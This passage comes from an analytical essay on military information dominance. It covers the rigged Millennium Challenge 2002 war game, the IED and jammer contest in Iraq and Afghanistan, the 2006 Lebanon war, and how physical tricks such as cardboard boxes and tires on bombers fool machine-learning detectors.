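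H. R. McMaster, one of the doctrine's sharpest critics, argued in *Crack in the Foundation* (2003) that American planners had wrongly come to assume they would have near-certain knowledge of the enemy in future wars. His experience at 73 Easting gave him reason to doubt that assumption. As a captain there, he led a troop of tanks and armored scout vehicles over a low rise in a sandstorm and met dug-in Iraqi tanks at close range, with little warning of where they were. The troop won in about 23 minutes without losing a vehicle, because its crews had good sights and had trained to fire first when surprised.

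## The Millennium Challenge war game of 2002

From July 24 to August 15, 2002, the US military tested its ideas about network-centric warfare in Millennium Challenge 2002, the largest war game it had ever held. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, organized the game at a cost of about $250 million. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* lists more than 13,500 troops at 25 locations. Some of them maneuvered on training grounds while computers simulated the rest of a war set in 2007. A few days in, Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who played the enemy, sank much of the American fleet, and the organizers put the ships back in play.

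The game has since become a standard example of a clever opponent with simple tools beating an advanced force. The best source for checking that story is Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report he finished three days before the game ended. The National Security Archive (2024), a group that works to open government records, publicized the report's declassification.

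### Rapid Decisive Operations

The war game tested a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had asked for campaigns that would take weeks instead of months. To achieve this, planners wanted to use diplomacy and money as well as bombs to put pressure on the few things an enemy most depended on, an approach they called effects-based operations. It required a very detailed understanding of the enemy, which a system called operational net assessment was supposed to supply.

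Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, explained operational net assessment in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), the transcript of a Pentagon briefing that September. Working by hand, his staff had combined material from about seven separate intelligence systems and arranged it in a matrix of causes and effects, so that planners could look up what would probably follow from an action. Two years earlier, Cash had imagined a "smart box" that would take in a problem and produce courses of action, which is roughly what AI planning tools are now meant to do. A later commentary, *The US Military Rigged a War Game*, likens operational net assessment to the Pentagon's current AI-assisted command program.

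The American side, called Blue, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Van Riper's side, Red, had 90. Red represented an unnamed Gulf country that resembled Iran or Iraq. A rogue general there had seized disputed islands after an earthquake and was charging ships for safe passage. Blue had to reopen the shipping lanes and eliminate the general's chemical and biological weapons. A control group under a retired general, Gary Luck, managed the game and ruled on the results.

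Van Riper already distrusted the command's games. *Millennium Challenge* (2015), Micah Zenko's account based on interviews with most of the senior officials, describes a game from the year before in which controllers told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. Blue's commander had never known where the missiles were, but the controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. When Van Riper complained, the command promised him an honest game the next year. Just before that game, General William Kernan, who led the command, told reporters that Red "has the ability to win here."

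The equipment rules favored Blue. Red could use only what such a country could plausibly own in 2007, while Blue had weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to field until later, including an airborne laser. By Van Riper's count, Blue's ships fired 67 more missile interceptors than the Navy would have owned even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

### The attack on the fleet

Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept almost anything his forces transmitted, so Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier. It discouraged cell and satellite phone calls except on routine matters, and encoded even those. Control towers used flashing lights to signal aircraft to take off. Van Riper described his style of command as being "in command and out of control." Red's senior officers had worked together for years, so he could give them broad orders and let them settle the details without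 asking him.

In his report, Van Riper also explained why he attacked first. Blue sent a list of demands dated July 20 and a second one on July 25, with a deadline two days later. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of striking threats before they developed, so he took the deadline to mean the start of an invasion. He tried twice to open talks and failed. On July 26, Red flew a rehearsal over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue did not react. When a second group of American amphibious ships came through the strait into the Gulf early the next morning, Van Riper decided that he had to strike.

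Red fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft with their radios off. According to Zenko, speedboats full of explosives attacked at the same time. The missiles overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system the fleet used to track and stop them. Van Riper recalled that the battle took "five, maybe ten minutes."

Some of the best-known details come from leaks and are more colorful than Van Riper's own report. That October, the U.S. Naval Institute (2002) reported in its magazine, *Proceedings*, that messengers used motorcycles and that a code word in a broadcast call to prayer set off an attack by small boats. Wikipedia's article *Millennium Challenge 2002* repeats the motorcycle detail and reports that the boats sank a large part of the fleet.

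| Popular version | Released text of Van Riper's report |
|---|---|
| Motorcyclists carried Red's orders | Couriers carried the most sensitive messages; no mention of motorcycles |
| Red gave up electronic communications | Red kept them for urgent tactical messages and routine business |
| A code word in the call to prayer started the attack | No mention, though Blue suspected coded broadcasts and destroyed all three commercial stations in the south |
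| Swarms of small boats sank many ships | Small boats and similar craft "had minimal effects" |

The Red team communicated by simple means, but modern missiles did the damage. Its arsenal also included the SA-20, an advanced Russian-made air defense system. The game is therefore better evidence that an enemy can hide its intentions with simple communications than that cheap weapons can destroy a fleet.

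### Nineteen ships or four

Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Wikipedia's article says cruise missiles sank 16 ships, ten of them cruisers, and estimates that a real attack of this kind would have killed more than 20,000 people. The released text of Van Riper's report contains no such estimate.

A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare worked out for Van Riper what the missile hits would have done to each ship. The controllers, who had the final word, ruled that Red had sunk only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backward from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

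People call this ruling the refloating of the fleet. According to Zenko, Luck phoned Kernan to say that Van Riper had "just slimed all of the ships." Kernan had paratroopers and Marines waiting in North Carolina and California to practice a landing, so he ordered the controllers to restore the fleet. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* quotes a report that Van Riper had played in many such games and knew the controllers would reset this one for another round. In War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Dave Dilegge and Gary Anderson, a retired Marine colonel who worked on the red-team side, wrote that the controllers restored the fleet several times and took away some of Red's capabilities each time until Blue could hold its own.

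### The script

Van Riper complained mainly about what happened after the attack. The organizers had declared the hours from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. "non-experimental" because they lacked the staff to run the game around the clock. They changed the rules for those hours twice in the first week. Under the July 29 version, Blue's ground forces could start a fight at night, but Red's could not.

The same day, the exercise director began giving orders directly to Red's chief of staff. The controllers had Red switch on air defense radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If enough radars survived to threaten the landing, the controllers planned to turn them off in the computer. They also forbade Red to shoot at the transport aircraft bringing in the troops. Van Riper gave up command after six days and stayed on as an adviser.

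The controllers kept intervening in August. Blue could not gather enough force to take four defended islands, so the controllers had Red's troops surrender on two of them. On August 1 the controllers also put the position of Red's commander, whom Blue was hunting, into the simulation, but Blue's surveillance could not find him. From August 5 they scripted his location every day, until Blue's special forces killed him on August 9 as planned.

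Blue's commander had cited another special forces operation, against a terrorist group, as a success for operational net assessment. Van Riper wrote that the information for the operation came from the control group, and that staff linked the plan to the net assessment database only afterward.

The press learned of the dispute in August, when someone leaked one of Van Riper's emails to the *Army Times*. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that he "absolutely" believed nobody had rigged the game. Kernan's deputy, Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, denied that anyone had falsified the results. But according to Zenko, the command conceded in its own 752-page final report, which was unavailable to the public for years, that the controllers had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted," and that the scripting had guaranteed Blue's victory.

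Whether that amounts to rigging depends on what the command did with the result. A scripted battle is a reasonable way to give paratroopers practice, but it cannot show that a concept works. Anderson and Dilegge recall that the deputy commander declared the concepts validated anyway. By September Kernan was more careful, sending only two of the four main concepts forward for approval and holding back effects-based operations and operational net assessment as unready.

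### The command's defense

Kernan and Cash had good answers to several of the charges. The live part of the game depended on aircraft that the Air Force could spare for only 36 hours, while American forces were fighting in Afghanistan. If the game had stopped when the fleet sank, thousands of troops would have gone home without training and most of the experiment would not have happened. Pace asked reporters whether it was better to leave him dead for 13 days or revive him and get "13 more days' worth of experiment."

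The ban on chemical weapons had a similar explanation. Van Riper planned to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland. Kernan said that in a real war American commanders would have waited for the gas to clear or landed somewhere else, but the borrowed aircraft and limited training areas allowed neither. Kernan's argument is stronger than the one Van Riper heard at the time, that a gas attack was out of character for the general he was playing. Van Riper replied that the command's own profile of this general included a readiness to use gas against an invasion.

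Kernan's most damaging point was about the sinking itself. The real ships taking part had to stay in set lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic. When the organizers tied the simulation to those ships, the whole simulated fleet moved close to the enemy's shore. Kernan said the Navy would normally have fought from beyond the horizon. The software for the ships' simulated defenses had also been built for battles on the open sea. In crowded waters it began firing at civilian ships and airliners, so the organizers switched part of it off. Wikipedia's article, citing the command's report, adds that the simulation was slow to pass surveillance data to Blue.

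Van Riper's naval expert corrected for one of these faults. After learning that Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, he removed every such hit from his count, and the losses fell by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. But he did not correct for the fleet's position near the shore or its defenses against missiles fired from land or ships, so 19 ships is not a reliable forecast of losses in a real battle.

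Some of Van Riper's later critics add that his couriers traveled at the speed of light and that his fishing boats fired missiles longer than their own hulls. Kernan and Cash mentioned neither problem at the briefing, though both would have helped their case, and Van Riper's report does not give travel times for the couriers. The point about couriers still matters because slowness is the main drawback of staying off the radio. The Naval Institute's article argued that an enemy who depends on messengers should fall further behind an opponent who can talk instantly. It also questioned whether so many boats could coordinate a surprise attack on ships that kept moving. If Red's messages did arrive at once, the game left out the best reason to expect Blue to win a longer fight. The omission would matter less for the opening attack, since couriers can deliver orders for a planned strike well in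 advance.

### What Blue's staff missed

However many ships sank, the most useful evidence about information dominance is that operational net assessment was supposed to warn Blue's staff of an attack like Red's and did not. "Well, obviously, it failed," Cash told reporters. He and the other organizers, who could see both sides, had watched Red prepare and wondered why Blue's staff did not notice.

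Blue had some of the right information. Van Riper quoted an intelligence summary, written before the game, that described Red's flights over water as training to hit an important American ship with many missiles almost simultaneously. The net assessment database also recorded that Red usually avoided electronic communications. Yet when Blue's strikes damaged Red's communications, even the controllers assumed that Red would switch to cell and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. They dropped the idea only after Van Riper's side briefed them in detail. These were failures of inference that better sensors would have done little to prevent.

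Bell himself suspected an attack. Cash thought that Bell had picked up the danger in long online discussions with other commanders, and that Bell's instincts did not match his staff's advice. Cash could not explain why nobody acted on the suspicion, but he admitted that the organizers had "really constrained the staff" by requiring them to use the new tools, and that his command had oversold operational net assessment as a "know-all, see-all tool." This supports the overconfidence claim, although the system's designers, as well as its users, had too much faith in it.

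In a later mistake that followed the same pattern, Blue bombed a store of chemical weapons without knowing everything inside. The strike would have spread the contents among civilians. Cash blamed the net assessment for containing no warning. According to Van Riper, the controllers officially ruled that the strike had harmed nobody.

Cash said Blue's methods for disrupting information systems also "gained very little" against the less sophisticated parts of Red's force, because there was not much to disrupt. Schneider later made the same point about digitally independent armies. Blue did better when it targeted Red's money and some of the people who supported its commander.

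The game gives less support to the fragility claim. Nobody played the same battle with a staff that used ordinary intelligence methods, so the game cannot show that operational net assessment left Blue worse off. The Naval Institute's article suggested that the result might reflect Van Riper's skill more than any flaw in the new concepts, much as Biddle had attributed part of the Gulf War victory to the Iraqis' lack of skill.

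Other parts of the technology worked. Bell's corps joined the game with less than two weeks' notice, after the original headquarters left for Afghanistan. Kernan said that a small team of specialists and the new communications tools helped the corps do in days what had previously taken weeks or months. Blue's commander, aboard a transport plane, could plan a landing while in touch with more than 400 planners and officers. The Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003), an outside review for the Pentagon, ranked the headquarters and the shared communications among the game's strongest results. Task force members were not convinced that the game had shown much about effects-based operations, and they had trouble understanding what operational net assessment was.

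Blue's success against Red's air defenses is harder to credit. The general in charge of Blue's air forces said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door," but some of Red's radars were on because the controllers had ordered it.

Bell told Zenko that the defeat had taught him a great lesson, and estimated that he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands in Europe and Korea. Van Riper said in an interview reproduced in *The Millennium Challenge Of 2002* (2025) that the wasted money angered him less than sending an unproven idea to forces in the field. By the time of the September briefing, General Tommy Franks, who would lead the invasion of Iraq six months later, was installing the airborne planning system in his aircraft.

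## Roadside bombs, rockets and insurgents, 2003 to 2021

American troops reached Baghdad three weeks after they invaded Iraq in March 2003. Within months, insurgents were attacking their convoys with homemade bombs, which the military calls improvised explosive devices (IEDs). US forces had reported fewer than two dozen of these bombs in Afghanistan in 2002. By mid-2004, according to a *Washington Post* series quoted in Small Wars Journal, IED attacks in Iraq were approaching 15 a day.

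The insurgents also had no separate command network to attack. Nextgov's *The hidden killers* (2007) quotes John Garstka, who had co-written the best-known article on network-centric warfare, as saying that in earlier wars "we just shut the power down." In Iraq the insurgents used the same communications network as the rest of the population, so American forces could not simply switch that network off.

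### Triggers and jammers

Some early bombs used only a wire and a battery. Insurgents then turned to two-way radios and garage-door openers, which let a bomber watch from a distance and set off the charge as a vehicle passed. Atkinson (2007) reported in *If you don't go after the network* that by early 2006, 70 percent of the bombs in some parts of Iraq were radio-controlled. American staff listed the frequencies in a file known as the Mother of All Spreadsheets.

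The United States responded with jammers, which drown out the trigger's signal. Some early devices jammed each other, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*. Later models picked out and blocked the signals much more precisely. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of developing and fielding one type of jammer at $2.3 billion, and insurgents got around it by changing the trigger.

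Many bombers went back to the command wire, a cable that runs from the bomb to someone with a button. A jammer cannot block a wire, but the bomber has to stay close by, and StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2011) reported that more bombers were dying as a result. Pressure plates, which set off the bomb under a vehicle's weight, need neither a radio signal nor a person nearby. But they kill civilians, which reduced support for the Taliban.

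Between 2006 and 2007, Americans pushed rollers ahead of their vehicles to set off the pressure plates early, and the bombers responded by burying the charge some distance back from the plate. The charge then exploded under the vehicle when the roller reached the plate. Goldfarb and Lindsay would call this changing the problem, since the jammers and rollers still worked as designed but protected against fewer of the bombs.

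### What the money bought

In 2006 the Pentagon set up the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) to lead the effort against roadside bombs. *Warfighter Support* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put JIEDDO's funding at over $18 billion. A later GAO text, reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Counter-IEDs*, adds $40 billion for mine-resistant vehicles.

In 2007 the Congressional Research Service attributed over 70 percent of American combat casualties in Iraq and 50 percent of those in Afghanistan to roadside bombs, according to Sources and Methods' *SAM Afghan Edition, Part II* (2007). War on the Rocks' *How the IED Won*, by the Navy bomb-disposal officer Jason Shell, puts their toll across both wars at more than 3,500 Americans killed and more than 30,000 wounded.

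Armor and jammers saved lives. Shell reports that in Iraq it took about five attacks to cause one casualty at first and about 20 later. But a $265 bomb could disable a $525,000 vehicle, and even 20 bombs cost only $5,300. In Afghanistan the number of attacks per casualty fell from 14 to 11 by 2010. Coalition losses there dropped after Afghan forces took the lead in 2012. Bomb attacks on Afghan forces more than doubled that year.

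Trebbi and colleagues used declassified military records to study 94,679 bomb incidents in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. The records included 36,681 explosions and 43,420 bombs that troops neutralized, so about 46 percent of the planted bombs went off. That share hardly changed in eight years, and an explosion at the end was as likely to hurt coalition troops as one at the beginning. Shell is more positive, reporting that the share of bombs found and cleared rose from 40 to 60 percent by the end of 2011. He starts from the first months of each war, though, so some of the improvement may have come before 2006.

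A constant success rate does not prove that the money was wasted. Trebbi and colleagues model a bomb's chance of success as A/(A + D), where A is the insurgents' ability to attack and D is the government's ability to defend. Each side improves by investing and by learning from what the other side used in the previous round. A new defense therefore protects troops now, but the bombers also learn from it, and they can learn more when a rich government spends heavily. In a two-round version of the model, the success rate stays constant only if the government's rate of learning, divided by the insurgents' rate, equals the square of the ratio between their budgets. The model implies that more bombs would have succeeded if the government had stopped investing. This is plausible but can't be tested directly, because nobody could observe the same war without jammers.

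GAO found in 2010 that JIEDDO had no reliable way to measure the overall effect of its spending. Its director, Lieutenant General Michael Oates, said in DVIDS's *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* that troops had been finding about half the bombs since 2004. The best results, sometimes 80 percent, came from foot patrols with a local partner and a dog. The Washington Times (2012) quoted JIEDDO as saying it had had better statistical results with handheld sensors. Both methods require soldiers to walk close to the bombs.

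### Israel's war with Hezbollah in 2006

After Millennium Challenge, Joint Forces Command had held back effects-based operations as unready. But Israel built its own version into its military doctrine in 2006, shortly before it went to war with Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement that dominated southern Lebanon. *We Were Caught Unprepared*, a US Army study of the war (Matthews 2008), found that the doctrine's Israeli supporters had come to believe that precise air strikes on critical military systems could completely immobilize an enemy. They thought Israel would need few or no ground troops, because it would not have to destroy the enemy's forces.

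The war began on July 12, when Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers. Kerch writes in *An Analysis of Second Lebanon War* that Israel's government expected a massive air campaign to bring Hezbollah and the Lebanese government to terms without a ground war.

Hezbollah had been preparing for such a campaign since Israeli troops left southern Lebanon in 2000. It had dug bunkers into the hills and stocked them with food and ammunition. Its commanders could talk over buried cables, which Israel could not jam, and local units had the supplies and authority to keep fighting if they lost contact with headquarters.

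Early in the war, Israeli aircraft destroyed many of the launchers for Hezbollah's longer-range rockets. Those launchers were large and few, and Israeli intelligence had located many of them beforehand. But most of Hezbollah's rockets had a range of only about 20 kilometers. A small crew could fire one from a simple frame or a prepared pit and take cover before an aircraft arrived. Thousands of these rockets were hidden in villages and valleys near the border, and destroying one launcher hardly affected the rest. Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets in 34 days, including more than 200 on the last full day. Stopping them would have required infantry to occupy the launch areas, and Israel did not begin a large ground offensive until the war's final days.

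Matthews blames poorly understood theories and an almost complete reliance on air power. One Israeli general told him that the doctrine was "a completely mistaken concept that could not succeed." But Israel's ground forces also did badly, after years of training for a different job. An Israeli quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre compared the army of those years to "a large SWAT team" for fighting terrorism in cities. The Strategy Bridge's *Thinking Critically* argues against Matthews that strategic mistakes matter more than planning mistakes, and CSIS's *Lessons of the 2006 Israeli-Hezbollah War* concludes that Israel's tactics served no plausible grand strategy. Because so many things went wrong at once, we can't tell from this war how much damage the doctrine did by itself.

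Hezbollah also fought more like a conventional army than its reputation as an elusive guerrilla force suggests. Biddle and Friedman drew on 36 interviews with Israelis who had been in a position to watch it fight, and found that its fighters defended prepared positions, often for hours, and sometimes counterattacked. Matthews also describes a largely conventional defense from fixed positions. This fits Biddle's earlier argument about the Gulf War, that armies survive modern weapons by digging in, hiding and training well. Bunkers and cheap rockets worked for Hezbollah because it had spent six years learning to use them, though such preparation did not prevent far heavier losses to Israel in 2024.

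### The Mattis memorandum

Two years after the war in Lebanon, Joint Forces Command abandoned the ideas it had tested in Millennium Challenge. Its commander by then, Marine general James Mattis, ordered the command in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations* to stop using or promoting effects-based operations and operational net assessment, the system that had failed to warn Blue's staff. Roosevelt dates the order to August 14, 2008.

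Mattis objected mainly that the method assumed planners could predict how an enemy would react. He distinguished between closed systems, such as power grids and railways, and the societies and armies that use them. Engineers can work out how losing a substation will affect a grid, but no one can calculate how a government will respond to the blackout, because its leaders choose their response. Mattis wanted to keep the method for choosing targets in closed systems. For everything else, he wanted commanders to state their intent clearly and leave subordinates to act on it.

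Mattis also complained that effects-based thinking had created "a counterproductive information appetite in American headquarters." A staff that believes the right data will make war predictable keeps asking for more data before it acts. He admitted that the military had rushed some concepts into use before experiments or combat had proved them. Van Riper had made a similar complaint in 2002.

Mattis relied on his own judgment and other people's studies, and he simplified some cases. For example, he listed Kosovo among the wars in which precision strikes alone had been ineffective, but the threat of heavier bombing had helped end that war. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) replied that the original effects-based concept had never required perfect intelligence, and that officers had applied it badly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO*,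 the US Air Force later endorsed an effects-based approach in its own doctrine despite his criticism.

### What mechanized armies learn from civilians

Mattis thought headquarters were asking for more knowledge of the enemy than they could ever get. In *Rage against the Machines* (2009), the political scientist Jason Lyall and the army officer Isaiah Wilson argued that modern armies had also become worse at getting it. They collected data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 in which the rebels fought mainly as guerrillas and there were at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterward, and the record of weaker states fell just as steeply.

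In Lyall and Wilson's explanation, nineteenth-century soldiers dealt with the population constantly because their armies bought or seized supplies locally. They learned the language, the local feuds and who held power. They were often brutal, but they knew whom to punish and reward. A mechanized army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and travels in vehicles. It has fewer soldiers on foot and learns little from civilians, a condition Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation." It cannot tell insurgents from bystanders, so it hurts the wrong people and drives others to join the rebels.

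To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each army by its number of armored vehicles in the year before the war, and sorted the armies into four groups. In wars after 1917, going from the least to the most mechanized group cut the expected probability of a government victory by 50 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 89 percent. Some political conditions had effects at least as large. Foreign occupiers were 59 percent less likely to win, and rebels with both outside aid and a refuge across the border reduced the government's chances by 87 percent.

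Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004:

| | 101st Airborne Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Armored and other vehicles counted | 296 | 1,690 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | About 68 | About 10 |
| Daily patrols | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles, by a 35,000-strong task force that included the division |

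The 4th Infantry Division was the most technologically advanced in the US Army, but it measured its progress in firefights and enemy casualties and largely missed the insurgency forming around it in the summer of 2003. An officer in the 101st Airborne Division said nobody could make contact with people "at 20-30 miles an hour," and the division's soldiers talked to shopkeepers, imams and tribal leaders and set up a telephone tip line.

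Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that the comparison is suggestive at best. They surveyed only 25 soldiers and marines, and much of their documentary evidence came from the 101st. The 4th also had to control Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and home to many of his generals, where hostility to the Americans would have been strong however they patrolled.

Later studies have weakened the theory. *Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome* (Scarinzi, 2021) examined Britain's campaign against Greek Cypriot rebels from 1955 to 1959. Britain had almost 31,000 soldiers on Cyprus by the end of 1956 and no more than 60 light scout cars, so under the theory it should have learned much from the population. It did not, because most Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece and Britain refused it. The case also exposes a flaw in Lyall and Wilson's data. They measured the whole British Army, so they put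 Britain in the second most mechanized group, although its force on Cyprus was mostly infantry and police.

Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, tested a different prediction, that mechanized armies will kill more civilians if they cannot identify insurgents. In conflicts from 1989 to 2016, Mehrl found no link between a government's mechanization and the number of civilians its forces deliberately killed. Rebels facing more mechanized armies killed more civilians, possibly because they were losing and resorted to coercion.

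Van Wie's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* summarizes research with Jacob Walden which found that mechanized units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot between 2004 and 2008. A crew behind armor has more time to check a target before firing, and its stabilized guns are more accurate. Van Wie and Walden think that how commanders use a force matters more than how many vehicles it has. In 2006 an American armored brigade arrived in Ramadi, where insurgents controlled most of the city and carried out nearly 100 attacks a day. The brigade used its tanks to clear districts, then set up 12 outposts and sent more soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months, and information from residents helped the brigade find the remaining insurgent cells.

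If the same holds for AI, software should do less harm to an army that keeps sending people out to talk to civilians than to one that relies on screens for its information. This is an inference from evidence about tanks, and none of these studies measured the effect of sensors or software.

### Raids on the bomb makers

Data helped make up for some of the lost contact. JIEDDO had moved from finding bombs to finding the people who built and paid for them. Technicians recovered fingerprints and other traces from the devices, and analysts combined these with other intelligence to choose whom to raid. Shell credits this work with helping American forces kill or capture 691 "high-value terrorists" in Iraq over 18 months.

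Special operations forces under General Stanley McChrystal used similar methods on a larger scale. Troops brought back phones and documents from each raid, and analysts immediately searched them for the next target, sometimes in time for another raid the same night. McChrystal later wrote that his task force went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006. This is a strong argument for combining data quickly. The analysts had a well-defined task and a constant supply of new evidence. Each raid also soon showed whether they had found the right house, while drone crews looking for trucks under trees rarely get such clear feedback.

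How much the raids reduced the violence is less certain. The 18 months in Shell's account coincided with the arrival of extra American troops and with the Awakening, in which Sunni tribesmen began working with the Americans against the insurgents. Shell finds it difficult to separate the effects of the three. The tribesmen also knew who the insurgents were, so the targeting in those months may have worked partly because of this political change.

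Supporters of the raids can argue that the targeting succeeded and the wars were lost for political reasons. The later history of Iraq and Afghanistan largely supports them. In 2014 the Islamic State, the successor to a group the task force had hunted for years, captured Mosul from an Iraqi army that collapsed. In August 2021 the Taliban entered Kabul as the Afghan government fell apart. Better databases would not have made either government's soldiers loyal. The raids are therefore evidence against the fragility claim, and the outcomes show that a force can hit its targets without achieving its war aim.

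Shell disputes that the military won tactically and lost only politically. Because of roadside bombs, troops who were supposed to protect the population rode in heavy vehicles that sped through towns or drove across farmers' fields, and the Americans divided Baghdad with 12-foot concrete walls. If Lyall and Wilson are even partly right, the armor that saved soldiers' lives also deprived them of information and goodwill. The Pentagon eventually gave up the goal of defeating the bombs as a strategic weapon, renamed JIEDDO and gave it a more modest mission, "to prepare for and adapt to battlefield surprise."

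## How simple tricks defeat machine learning, 2013 to 2026

Bomb makers in Iraq and Afghanistan got past American jammers by switching to triggers the jammers could not block. An enemy can similarly get past a machine-learning model by changing how its vehicles look on camera.

Engineers train an image-recognition model to identify missile launchers from examples, without giving it a definition. They collect thousands of labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its labels match the human ones. The procedure favors any feature that predicts the right label in those pictures, even one unrelated to launchers. If most of the launchers in the collection stood on bare sand at midday, the model may come to rely on short shadows and a pale background as much as on the launch tubes. Engineers then test the model on pictures they held back from the same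 collection. The shadows predict the label there too, so the model scores well, but the test doesn't measure how it will perform at dusk or in snow.

Distribution shift can make a good detector perform badly even when the software has no fault. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, list changes in viewpoint, scale, lighting and environment among the shifts that still cause problems for detectors used on aerial images. All of these occur in ordinary military use, even without enemy interference.

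### The missile seen from above

In late 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put the program's accuracy after the switch at "maybe about 25 percent," while its confidence was about 90 percent. "It was confidently wrong," he said, and blamed the people who had chosen the training data.

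Models often assign high confidence to errors of this kind. A model calculates its confidence from the same learned features as its label, so a misleading feature can both cause the wrong label and raise the confidence in it. Officers who trust the confidence score without checking it will accept the error.

The evidence is one officer's spoken summary, with no published data behind it. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders cannot tell which change lowered the score. A later article in Air Force Times says the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions," but Defense One described a test of an experimental program, not its use in the field. Simpson did not think the result was a reason to give up on AI for finding targets. A model trained on data from both angles might well have passed.

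Getting those extra angles is harder for an army than for a car company. Missy Cummings, a former Navy aviator whose research Defense One cites, traces brittleness to training data with too many pictures from one vantage point and too few from others. A company that builds driverless cars can send out a vehicle to film more pedestrians, but an army can't do the same with Russian or Chinese missiles, and an air force may have plenty of overhead imagery and little else. Engineers fill the gap with synthetic pictures generated from real ones. These can add new angles and weather, but they can't easily include a disguise that the engineers haven't thought of.

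### Marines under a cardboard box

An enemy does not need to understand machine learning to cause a distribution shift. The standard example is in *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon analyst. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA) Squad X program was meant to help infantry squads notice what was around them. According to Business Insider's account of the book, engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system with a team of Marines. The Marines then made up a game to test it, in which eight of them put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it undetected.

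Marines fooled a DARPA robot's detection system with simple tricks. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and another carried branches from a fir tree. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* explains that the engineers had trained the system to detect people walking. A somersaulting Marine or a moving box did not resemble anything in its training data, although even a bored sentry would have noticed either.

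The story rests on one person's memory. The excerpt that circulated online names Scharre's source only as "Phil," and the press accounts mostly repeat that excerpt. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* changes one detail, placing the Marines behind a tree. None of these accounts reports how often the detector caught people who approached normally, so the story shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

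The Marines also had an advantage that most enemies lack, because they had worked with the robot for nearly a week and saw at once whether a trick succeeded. An insurgent has to infer what the other side's software misses by seeing which trucks return. That is slower and gets people killed, but the truck drivers in Laos learned the gunships' schedule in much the same way.

### Tires on bombers

In August 2023, a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 Air Base with tires laid over its wings and body. Ukraine had repeatedly attacked the base with long-range drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tires were meant to confuse missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with stored images. Ukraine had received British and French cruise missiles that use infrared imaging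 to home in on targets, and had begun using one of its own. Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2.

The War Zone's headline says the US military had confirmed this explanation, but the official it quotes did not go that far. The original remark is in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), a transcript of a public discussion. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave a "classic unclassified example" in which tires on top of a plane's wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize the plane. Moore did not name Russia or any missile. The remark is good evidence about computer vision but weak evidence about Russian intentions, and a missile that matches stored pictures may not use a learned model at all. The remark also does not show whether the tires saved any aircraft. The War Zone's earlier report,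 *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, said their effectiveness was unknown.

Moore worried mainly that Central Command depended on models that their developers might update only twice a year. If it took six months to teach a model about tires, the enemy could lay something else on the wings the next day. Gregory Allen, who chaired the discussion, said that stop signs stay red from week to week, but cited a colleague's view that models in Ukraine had to change every week because Russian tactics did.

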